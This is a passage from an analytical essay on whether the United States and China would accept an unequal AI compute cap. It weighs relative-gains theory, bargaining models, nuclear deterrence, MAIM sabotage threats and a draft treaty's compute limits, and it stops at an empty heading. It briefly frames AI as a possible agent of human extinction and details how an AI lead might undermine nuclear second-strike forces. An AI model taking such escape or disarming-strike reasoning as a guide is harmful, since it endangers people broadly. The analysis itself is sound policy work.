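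They don't ask governments to be as pessimistic as they are, since they consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and many experts put the chance at around that level. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They also estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They use this estimate to argue that a halt has to include China, but it also means that Washington would have given up only a short lead.

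The earlier example used payoffs of 100 and 60 for a race that ends well, 95 and 70 for a cap, and 0 for both governments in a catastrophe. Using 0 probably understates this argument, because extinction is surely worse than having no wealth or power. Suppose instead that both governments value extinction at −1,000 and that the cap removes the danger entirely.

| Chance of catastrophe without a cap | Washington refuses if a catastrophe counts as 0 | Washington refuses if it counts as −1,000 |
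| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | at any k | at any k |
| 1% | at any k | if k is above 0.41 |
| 2% | at any k | if k is above 1.2 |
| 5% | at any k above 0 | if k is above 3.8 |
| 10% | if k is above 0.45 | if k is above 9.5 |

If the danger is 10%, the American gain rises from 5 to 105 and the Chinese gain from 16 to 116. The gap stays at 11, but it is now small compared with what each country gains, so only a government with an extreme dislike of Chinese gains would refuse. Counted this way, Scher and colleagues' 10% argument is strong, and it doesn't require Washington to stop caring about the balance of power.

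### A government that thinks the risk is small

At a 0.1% danger, Washington refuses at any k in both columns because it expects the cap to leave the United States worse off, even if it ignores China's gain. Side payments and better inspections wouldn't address that objection, though a large enough payment might still buy agreement. The cap's supporters would need evidence about how dangerous AI is.

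Governments seem closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. Trump's and Bessent's statements around the Shenzhen meeting suggest that Washington still wasn't worried enough in November 2026. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They may be right, but that depends on leaders being persuaded, and institutionalist theory doesn't explain how a government would come to believe in a catastrophe it hasn't seen.

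A government can also take the danger seriously and think that a lead reduces it. Anthropic argues for a large American lead in this way. If Washington puts the danger at 20% in a close race but 5% in a race it leads comfortably, and it expects to lead comfortably, it should use the 5% figure. With that figure, it would refuse at any k above zero in the first column of the table. Scher and colleagues reject the premise because they don't believe any likely lead would be long enough to solve the technical problem.

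The table's figures also favor the cap because they are calculated for one that works perfectly. Suppose the danger is 20% without a cap and 10% with one, perhaps because other countries continue or because better algorithms make small training runs dangerous. If a catastrophe counts as 0, the American gain falls from 15 to 5.5 and the Chinese gain from 22 to 15. Washington would then refuse the cap at any k above 0.58, compared with about 2.1 if the cap worked perfectly. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues bans some AI research and extends enforcement to countries outside it to keep the remaining danger low. These measures make the treaty more intrusive, but a weaker treaty would give a government that fears China's gains more reason to refuse.

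Washington might also want a cap for reasons other than preventing extinction. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt could reduce the risks of mass unemployment, destabilizing weapons and misuse by criminals, and that governments may support it for those reasons alone. But some of these dangers are less evenly shared than extinction. A government that expects AI to weaken its rival's nuclear deterrent may see an opportunity for itself, so the common interest in a cap is strongest where neither side believes it could win.

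## The view that relative gains matter only when force is usable

Grieco treats dislike of a rival's gains as part of what states want, and gives it the coefficient k. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the American political scientist Robert Powell leaves this dislike out. In his model, each state cares only about how well it does itself over time, but it worries about a rival's relative gains because the rival may later use force against it. Many of the differences between neorealists and liberal institutionalists are then special cases of this one model.

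Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares the approach to economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want to maximize profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by their different markets. If realists and liberals instead attribute different preferences to states, no evidence about what states do can settle their dispute. Miller adds that anarchy can't explain why states worry about gaps in some cases and not in others, because anarchy is always present.

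### How a rival's gain becomes a loss

Suppose two states can sign a deal that benefits both but strengthens one more than the other. The state that gains more could later use its extra strength to attack. The other state foresees this and subtracts the loss it expects from an attack from what the deal gives it now. If war would harm the attacker so much that attacking would never be worthwhile, the other state expects no such loss and signs even though its rival gains more. If war would do the attacker little harm, the expected loss may exceed the present gain, in which case the other state refuses.

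To put invented numbers on this, let China and the United States each hold half of everything they dispute, and let each expect to end up with half if they fought. A compute cap then strengthens China enough to raise its expected share from fighting to 0.6. If p is that expected share, c is the cost of fighting (in the same units) and q is the share China already holds, an attack pays when

p − c > q

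Before the cap, China can't gain by attacking, because it would bear the cost of a war to win what it already has. After the cap, whether an attack is worthwhile depends on that cost, which this table assumes is the same for both countries.

| Cost of fighting | China's payoff from attacking | Does an attack pay? | What the United States ends up with | Gain from the cap that Washington needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
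| 0.15 | 0.45 | no | 0.5 | anything above 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | yes | 0.35 | more than 0.15 |

Suppose the cap's other benefits, such as greater safety, are worth 0.04 to the United States and 0.1 to China. Washington signs if fighting costs 0.15 and refuses if it costs 0.05. Someone applying Grieco's formula would conclude that Washington's k was below 0.67 in the first case and above 0.67 in the second, even though Washington's preferences were the same in both. On Powell's view, k mostly reflects how usable force is. This would explain why Grieco expects k to be higher between adversaries and on security issues.

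In the example, China would gain from attacking after the cap only if the cost were below 0.1, the amount by which the cap shifts its expected share. The two numbers are equal because the example starts with the stakes divided as a war would divide them. Powell (1996) gives the more general rule that the danger depends on the disparity between the existing division and the distribution of power. If China held only 0.4 of the stakes before the cap, it would gain from attacking afterward at any cost below 0.2.

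Force that can be decisive at little loss to the attacker also undermines reciprocity, the institutionalists' main remedy. Reciprocity depends on later rounds, and Miller points out that there may not be any if one side can destroy the other.

### Concessions without a war

The main objection to Powell's argument is that a stronger state may not need to attack to gain from its strength. If China could profit from a war after the cap, Washington would do better to concede part of what is in dispute than to fight over it. The gap would then leave the United States worse off even without a war.

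Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) developed the standard model of such bargaining. Because war is costly for both sides, both always prefer some range of peaceful settlements to fighting. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications* derive the range. One state accepts any share above p minus its cost of fighting, and the other concedes any share up to p plus its own. In the example, China's share after the cap could be from 0.55 to 0.65 if fighting costs each side 0.05, and from 0.45 to 0.75 if it costs each 0.15.

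If the two governments settle in the middle of the range, China gets 0.5 before the cap and 0.6 after it, at either cost of war. Washington therefore loses 0.1 and should refuse any cap whose benefits to it are worth less than that. A higher cost of war doesn't reduce the loss, because it makes both sides equally keen to avoid a fight. The loss is also the same if China has all the bargaining power. In the slides, one state makes a demand that the other must accept or fight, and the most it can demand rises by 0.1 when p rises by 0.1.

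This result assumes that war follows if the two sides don't agree, whereas Powell's example assumes that things stay as they are until somebody attacks. Under Powell's assumption, if fighting costs 0.15 and Washington refuses, China can expect 0.45 from attacking but keeps 0.5 by doing nothing, so Washington can ignore the threat. That assumption seems closer to how most disputes between nuclear powers go, but a government can't be certain that its rival will back down, because it doesn't know exactly what a war would cost the other side. As MIT OpenCourseWare notes, each state has a reason to understate its costs.

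Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that fighting would cost China only 0.05, and a 70% chance that it would cost 0.15. Washington would lose 0.15 in the first case and nothing in the second, so its expected loss is 0.045. It would therefore refuse the cap, which was worth 0.04 to it, even though it thinks China would probably not attack. When Washington is uncertain about China's cost of fighting, its concern about relative gains rises gradually as force becomes more usable instead of appearing at a threshold.

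The claim that relative gains matter only when force is usable is therefore a little too strong. Relative gains can matter even when war is unlikely, as long as the stronger side can make a threat that the weaker side has some reason to believe. The threat could also be economic. In his 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement, Fearon counts state-led economic extortion alongside military danger. Powell's argument still holds where neither kind of threat is believable, because a gap in gains then does little harm.

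### Conflicts over terms that look like fear

Fearon also argues that scholars mistake haggling between states for relative-gains problems. A true relative-gains problem exists only if states can neither commit themselves not to use their gains for extortion later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. He complains that advocates of the relative-gains argument never explained when states would be unable to divide gains this way. Grieco answered that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect bargaining to fix this routinely.

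Grieco's own evidence is weak by this test. The European Community resisted trade codes that would have helped the United States more, but Fearon finds little sign that it feared American threats or extortion. It may have just wanted better terms. Michael Mastanduno, who studied American reactions to Japanese industrial policy, said explicitly that the immediate concern was economic well-being, not military security. These cases show that governments bargain hard over shares, which nobody disputed, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would turn down a safer world because its rival might later use force.

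The second condition is also easier to avoid with compute than with many other goods, because negotiators can set a cap at almost any level. If fighting costs 0.05 in the earlier example, the cap can shift the military balance toward China as long as China's expected share from fighting stays at 0.55 or below. A cap that strengthened China half as much as in that example would meet that limit. *Bargaining over power* extends this idea with a model in which states bargain over power itself as well as the stakes. It cites the 1772 partition of Poland as an example of exchanging territory, and the European Coal and Steel Community as an example of pooling resources to prevent a shift in power. Plan A's joint control of new chips would also be a kind of pooling.

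None of this makes a deal quick. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states each hold out for their preferred version of an agreement and both go without its benefits until one gives in. If the total benefit of a deal is 1 per year, the average wait in the slow outcomes he studies is

T = D / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

where D is the difference between the better and the worse terms, r is the yearly rate at which leaders discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state suffers per year without a deal.

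In his example, D is 1, the lack of a deal costs each side 5, and leaders discount the future at a rate r of 10%. These values make the better terms worth 20% more to a state than the worse ones. The average wait is one year, and the two sides agree within a year about 63% of the time. The average wait rises to five years if r is only 2%, or if r stays at 10% but the lack of a deal costs each side 1.

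That last result matters for AI because much of the harm in having no cap is the danger of the race. Two governments that consider the danger small will hold out longer over whether the ratio should be 10:1 or 5:1. Fearon also finds that when the states don't know how much delay hurts the other, the one that suffers less holds out longer and tends to get its way. A government badly frightened of AI would therefore have a reason to hide its fear during the talks, even though admitting it might persuade the other side that the danger was real.

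The leading state may also hold out because it expects its rival to give in first. In June 1955, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely. He thought the United States' greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out, not as a belief that no agreement could benefit both sides. An American official who expects China to stay short of chips could hold out on compute caps for the same reason. To outsiders, this would look much like a refusal over relative gains, but it could end if the forecast changed.

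### When a realist should prefer a limit to a race

Powell and Fearon explain why a state might refuse a deal. Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, asked whether refusing would make the state safer. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), he argued that states should sometimes choose arms control precisely because they can rely only on themselves. A state that refuses a limit has to race, and it may lose. Even if it wins, it may have frightened its rival into becoming more dangerous. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser therefore judges a buildup by whether it is the best available way for a state to protect itself.

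In the earlier example, the two countries hold half the stakes each. If fighting costs 0.15, a cap would leave each expecting half from a war before that cost. A race would give the United States a 60% chance of expecting 0.7 and a 40% chance of expecting only 0.3, for an average of 0.54, which is better than under the cap. But if the United States loses the race, China can expect 0.7 − 0.15, or 0.55, from an attack, which is more than the half it holds. The race therefore creates a 40% chance that the United States will face a rival that would profit from war, while the cap creates no such risk. If the United States wins, China faces the same danger.

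A government that wants only security should therefore accept this cap, while one that hopes to gain from a lead might prefer the race. The cap improves security most when the cost of fighting is greater than the shift the cap produces but smaller than the shift a race could produce. If the cost of fighting were 0.25, neither outcome of the race would make an attack worthwhile, so the cap would add little protection against war.

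Glaser (2012) criticizes analysts who look only at power and ignore how easy a country is to defend. Distance helps, especially across water, and nuclear weapons let a state deter a much richer and stronger one by threatening retaliation. Both apply to the United States and China, which gives each a reason to tolerate a larger gap than it could with a neighbour that had no nuclear weapons. Glaser's argument builds on older work about the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978) held that this dilemma eases when defence has the advantage or when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. AI chips make that distinction hard, since the same chip could help to find holes in a network or to close them.

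Mearsheimer objects in *Security Studies* that Glaser's theory is normative and doesn't explain how states behave. Miller accepts that self-help could lead to cooperation but complains that Glaser avoids saying how, or what institutions it would involve. Both points are fair, though a theory of what governments ought to do is useful to someone deciding whether to propose a cap.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often use arms-control talks to pursue a competitive advantage while speaking of peace. The United States might accept a limit because it makes war less likely, or because it restrains China where China is strongest. The treaty text could be the same in both cases, so a signature doesn't prove that either side has stopped caring about the gap.

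### Three quantities for a compute cap

If this view is right, the compute ratio and Grieco's k aren't enough for a government to judge a cap. It should first estimate how much the cap would change the expected outcome of a conflict, compared with what would happen without an agreement. The ratio is only a rough guide to that change, because moving from 10:1 to 5:1 might affect a war very little or a great deal. In *Microchips and sneakers*, a study of trade and conflict, the effects of trade similarly depend on the existing power gap and on how well each state can turn its gains into military power.

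Much of what a cap offers can't become military power. If it prevents a catastrophe in which China would have lost 60, that counts as a large Chinese gain in the earlier tables, but Beijing can't turn that gain into missiles. The gains that should worry Washington are the chips the cap lets China keep or add, what those chips can do, and any money the cap frees for weapons. A cap could therefore give China the larger total gain and still leave the military balance unchanged. Whether a lead in compute decides conflicts is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between cyberattack, intelligence and open war.

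The second quantity is what a state stands to lose by using force, including through retaliation, lost trade and the risk of escalation. Governments should estimate it separately for each kind of force, since sabotage risks smaller losses than war but also offers smaller gains. Nuclear retaliation makes an all-out attack extremely damaging to the attacker unless AI lets it disarm its victim first. Such a breakthrough would both raise the share the attacker could expect from fighting and reduce its losses.

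The third is how much of the shift the weaker side can undo before its rival acts. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, criticizes the relative-gains argument for ignoring that states can arm in response to a threat. Suppose both sides' gains were money in the case of the cap that was worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China. If China spent a quarter of its gain on weapons, the United States could match that 4 and still be 6 better off. Matching China would cost the United States more than it gained from the cap only if China spent more than 10/16 (62.5%) of its gain. Morrow finds that the division of the gains matters little unless states spend a large fraction of them on the military.

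His argument needs the weaker side to respond in time. In a separate model of arms races, Fearon considers how much a state can build before the other side reacts. If s is the shift that a cap produces and a is the fraction of it that the weaker side can undo before an attack, the attack pays when

s × (1 − a) > c

again assuming that the existing division matches what a war would have produced before the cap. With a shift of 0.1 and a cost of 0.05, the United States would have to undo at least half of the shift in time. A compute cap makes that harder than Morrow's trade example suggests. The most direct answer to more Chinese chips is more American ones, and Washington could add those only up to its own limit, unless it left the treaty.

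## Whether a lead in compute gives a usable military advantage

Compute affects military power indirectly. A government that rejects an unequal cap for military reasons has to believe that extra chips would eventually give its rival better weapons or better-run forces, and that these would change who gives way in a dispute. Extra chips could improve weapons and forces by letting a state train stronger models or run more copies of the models it has.

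A state that can gather enough chips for the largest training run can produce a model roughly equal to its rival's if its methods are as good, even if the rival owns many more chips. In its paper on China's preparations for containment, CSIS therefore considered national chip totals less important than whether China could concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. It expected doing so to become much harder by 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips.

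If the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 1 million, a training run that occupies 500,000 of them uses 5% of the leader's stock and half of the follower's. Both get the model, but during the run the leader has 19 times as much compute left for everything else. If the run needs 2 million, only the leader can complete it on schedule.

Extra copies help only as long as thinking is what holds the work up. If 60% of the time in a weapons programme goes on design and 40% on building and testing, then with n times the compute the programme takes

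0.4 + 0.6/n

of its original time, assuming that the copies can divide the design work perfectly. Ten times the compute makes the programme about 2.2 times as fast, and no amount of compute can make it more than 2.5 times as fast.

### Hacking, targeting and drones

Hacking is mostly thinking, so it should benefit most from compute. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Anthropic estimated others would match the model within six to 18 months. Even then, a country with more chips could search far more code. Ferguson thinks this favours attackers at first, because they can succeed with a single flaw that defenders have missed. But defenders can search their own code with the same models,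 and attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed.

Breaking into a network also doesn't win a war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, written for the American research institute RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly been tactical and fallen short of expectations. He expects AI to loosen some of the constraints on these operations more than others.

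The best recent evidence on targeting comes from the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, together with Anthropic's Claude to find and select targets, and the Pentagon says they struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI shortening military decisions from days to minutes. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in the war. He also points out that hitting targets so fast ran down stocks of some weapons that will take many months to replace. Even ten times as many chips would not have replenished those stocks. AI also seemed to offer no good answer when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone strikes.

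Drones need compute mainly to train their software, which a state can then copy onto as many drones as it can build. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the American military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things. ScienceBlog describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller force of better ones. The underlying idea dates from the First World War. In its usual form, a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units, so a side with half as many drones needs each one to be four times as good. This makes factories more important than data centres in drone warfare. Ferguson cites an American Marine general who thinks China may already be a peer in conventional forces such as ballistic missiles and drones.

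### A marginal lead and a decisive one

These advantages could matter a great deal in a war over an island, for example, and still be marginal in the sense that the loser survives and can go on resisting. A decisive advantage would let a state disarm, coerce or defeat its rival while keeping its own losses tolerable, which is very hard to do against a country with nuclear weapons.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how far economic superiority has helped the United States coerce nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength. Yet the United States has had little success in forcing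 Russia or North Korea to give up anything it cares about deeply. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends on which side is willing to run the greater risk, and the weaker side may care more.

A lead in AI might still allow slower coercion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, considers a state that weakens its rival in small steps, none serious enough to justify a nuclear reply. Nuclear threats are least believable against such pressure. They deter conquest much better, so the largest fears about compute depend on whether AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons.

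### The case that AI could break nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. To eliminate that ability, an attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once, before the victim can fire on warning, and then intercept whatever survives. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has prevented this. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce for the country that leads in AI.

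The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites would search up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The radar satellites would also track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be ready to shoot down surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might lower the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken a leader's moral reluctance to attack.

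His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. It easily could if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile.

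Pimpale's own evidence makes even a tenfold cut in costs look ambitious. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production, which includes welding, assembly and bought-in parts. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. This is true of some parts, such as the star trackers that satellites use to orient themselves.

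### The case that deterrence holds

Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine the same weapons and reach the opposite conclusion. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would need vast numbers of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. A state can hide launchers in tunnels or under netting and deploy cheap decoys. Decoys can also confuse missile defences, and a state could avoid those defences by delivering a weapon by underwater drone. Many of these countermeasures need no advanced AI, so a country with far fewer chips could still use them.

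Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to pass its position to a weapon and get the weapon there, and by then the launcher may have moved. At sea, better sensors would also need advances in batteries and miniature electronics, which more compute may speed up only a little.

The attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose there are 100 dispersed launchers with one missile each, and an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher.

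| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Destroying 99% of an enemy's nuclear missiles instead of 90% would be a remarkable military achievement, but the attacker would still probably lose a city. As Pimpale argues, missile defence helps a lot. If it stops nine in ten surviving missiles, an attack that destroys 99% is as good as one that destroys 99.9% without missile defence. But real failures aren't independent. One good decoy might fool the attacker about dozens of launchers, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real target.

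Command systems are a less certain case. An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might stop the order to fire from reaching them. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to do this, perhaps to delay retaliation while other forces attack. The American command system has more than 150 parts, though, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would have passed on launch authority if the country's leaders stopped responding.

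The sceptics have the stronger argument for the next several years, but it leaves gaps. Winter-Levy accepts that a dangerous window could open if AI turned into military advantage faster than rivals could adapt. Beijing would have years of warning of new satellites and interceptors, but it might have none if Washington became faster at analysing the images and signals it already collects. Extra compute should help most with this analysis.

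Views also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Many academics think an attack is pointless if it leaves the enemy with a tenth of its weapons. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and on that view losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Beijing can't be sure which view an American president would take in a crisis. China has fewer nuclear missiles than the United States, so it has more to fear from a given improvement in American targeting than the United States has from the same improvement in Chinese targeting.

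Fear of a disarming strike can do harm well before any country could carry one out. Horowitz argues that governments are more likely to adopt AI in risky ways when they are unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. They may also prepare to launch on warning of an attack or let junior commanders fire nuclear weapons. A compute lead could therefore make the leading country less safe without giving it a usable military advantage.

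### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the weaker side to act on that fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their view, a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might no longer be deterred by nuclear weapons. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises of restraint, but they could wreck the project first, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. Sabotage would start covertly and could escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance, a situation Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

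Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, are among the main critics. They worry that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. They also doubt that the threat would deter, because a government that stops its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged. In symbols, if success is worth v, the chance of sabotage is s, and sabotage costs c on top of the lost project, then racing beats stopping when

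(1 − s)v > sc

If a country loses nothing when its race is sabotaged (c = 0), racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain. If success is worth 10 (v = 10) and the chance of sabotage is 80%, c has to exceed 2.5 to deter racing. Wasted money and ruined data centres might be a large enough loss. A serious risk of war surely would be, but it would also make the threat of sabotage much more dangerous to carry out.

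In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that these risks come from the race itself. They add that sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival and forced it to spend heavily on protection. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft superintelligence treaty, objects that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months to years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get so far ahead, since the two countries' models are only months apart.

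The threat also depends on conditions that may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that each side needs to see enough of the other's work and be able to damage it. If projects became too secure for covert sabotage or hacking, missile strikes would be the only option left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

If the theory is right, an unequal cap is easier for both sides to accept. The leader gives up less than it seems to, because its rival would have disrupted a bid for dominance anyway. The follower can accept a lower quota as long as it can detect and stop such a bid, and inspections that reveal where the leader's chips are would help with both. But if the follower needs AI to get through the leader's AI-run cyber defences, a very small quota would remove the threat of disruption that made the inequality tolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues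 themselves think that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage.

Karl Mueller, one of the critics of MAIM, has since co-written a different strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller trace much of the danger to the belief that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the American AI industry to become more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Greater resilience would weaken the sabotage threat on which Hendrycks and colleagues rely, so a follower might want a larger quota in return.

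### A cap demanded by the weaker side

Pimpale doubts that a leading country would sign a treaty that benefits only the country behind it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a scenario in which this might happen. In early 2026, an American company working with the government builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China fails to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence, and threatens war unless they slow down. The United States agrees to slow down to avoid a conflict that could turn nuclear.

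Under the agreement, inspectors mainly check American data centres, because China has too little compute to need much monitoring. In return for accepting its position as the follower, China might get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. So China most wants the United States to stop using its chips to pull further ahead, and doesn't ask for equal chips.

Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible future rather than a forecast, and early 2026 passed without such a threat. The scenario also depends on Beijing's threat being believable, although war would be ruinous for China too. Ferguson thinks Beijing could act first in other ways, such as by asserting customs control over Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. If Washington took either danger seriously, it would have a selfish reason to accept limits on its lead.

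### Evidence that a compute lead can coerce

The clearest evidence that a lead in compute gives a usable military advantage would be a nuclear-armed state conceding something vital, such as territory, because of its rival's AI. The months after Mythos appeared were a weak test. American companies had a hacking tool that China apparently lacked, yet the reported results of the autumn summits include no major Chinese concession on security. The United States may not have sought one, and China may have made concessions in secret.

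Pimpale's argument would be stronger if interceptors got cheaper faster than missiles and decoys. Navies could test the claims about submarines by trying to track their own for months at a time, with decoys in the water, though they would probably keep the results secret. If China moved towards launch on warning, that would suggest its leaders were afraid, but it wouldn't show that their fear was justified.

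A military could isolate the effect of compute by running exercises in which both sides have the same weapons, data and models, but one has ten times as many chips. If the side with more chips won only slightly more often, a 10:1 ratio would be much less alarming than it looks. The Iran war doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the United States had more of almost everything.

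## Whether caps set below decisive capability remove the fear

The worst fears about a compute lead concern a few extreme outcomes, such as a strike that disarms a nuclear power. An agreement could forbid both countries from building AI capable of causing them. Below that level, one side might still have ten times the chips, but it couldn't use them to win, so the other would have less reason to mind the gap. China accepts roughly this arrangement in Scher and Thiergart's scenario of a slowdown under threat of war.

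### A step and a slope

Whether such a cap removes the fear depends on how military value rises with AI capability. In this example, capability is scored on an invented scale from 0 to 100, and the military balance is, as before, the share of the disputed stakes that a state could expect from a war. On a step-shaped curve, each point of lead adds 0.001 to the leader's share, but if only one state is past 80, it gains another 0.4. On a smooth curve, each point of lead adds 0.004 at every level of capability.

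| Situation | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's extra share, step | Leader's extra share, smooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 90 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Cap at 60, follower still behind | 60 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Cap at 60, follower has caught up | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If fighting costs 0.05, an attack is worthwhile whenever the extra share exceeds 0.05. On the step curve, the cap makes an attack pointless even with the leader still 20 points ahead. On the smooth curve, a 20-point lead is as dangerous at 60 as it was at 90. The cap then helps only if it lets the follower catch up to within 12.5 points, so governments would again be arguing about the size of the gap.

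The smooth curve also leaves more reason to cheat. Going five points over the cap adds 0.005 on the step curve and 0.02 on the smooth one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A similarly objected that governments that think AI is very dangerous "will just set the treaty capability cap lower, and still defect on it". Another reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when doing so doesn't benefit them, which is true but a weak basis for a treaty.

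The idea that military advantage jumps at a threshold has some merit. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI includes "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to matter. Nuclear retaliation probably has such a threshold, because a disarming strike has to succeed almost completely. In hacking and drone warfare, the advantage seems to grow more gradually with AI capability. Several thresholds can also add up to gradual growth if submarine tracking, missile defence and other such capabilities each become possible at a different level of AI.

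OpenAI's example also shows that a cap on AI capability may only delay a military breakthrough. In the example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, navies would have made as much progress as they would have made in a century at the old rate, even if the AI did not improve after 2030.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft treaty of November 2025 limits computation instead of capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They call their compute limits best guesses.

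| Activity | Size | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | above 10^24 operations | banned |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10^23 operations | banned |
| Any training below those bans | above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Any training | below 10^22 operations | no approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | only in a declared facility open to monitoring |

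Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly perform enough operations to violate the ban. The cluster rule also applies to any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, however slow they are. This partly corrects for the fact that H100-equivalents don't measure memory, which matters for chips like the H20.

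The ban on new models is strict, and its limit is the same for both countries. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. But owners could go on using the 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit by mid-2025. Each country would therefore enter the treaty with the best models it already had, and if the American ones were better, the United States would keep its lead.

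Scher and colleagues also chose the limit to guard against a different danger, superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system could fall far short of that and still be very good at finding submarines, so a limit that leaves a comfortable margin against extinction may not leave one against a decisive advantage.

### Plan A's rising ceiling

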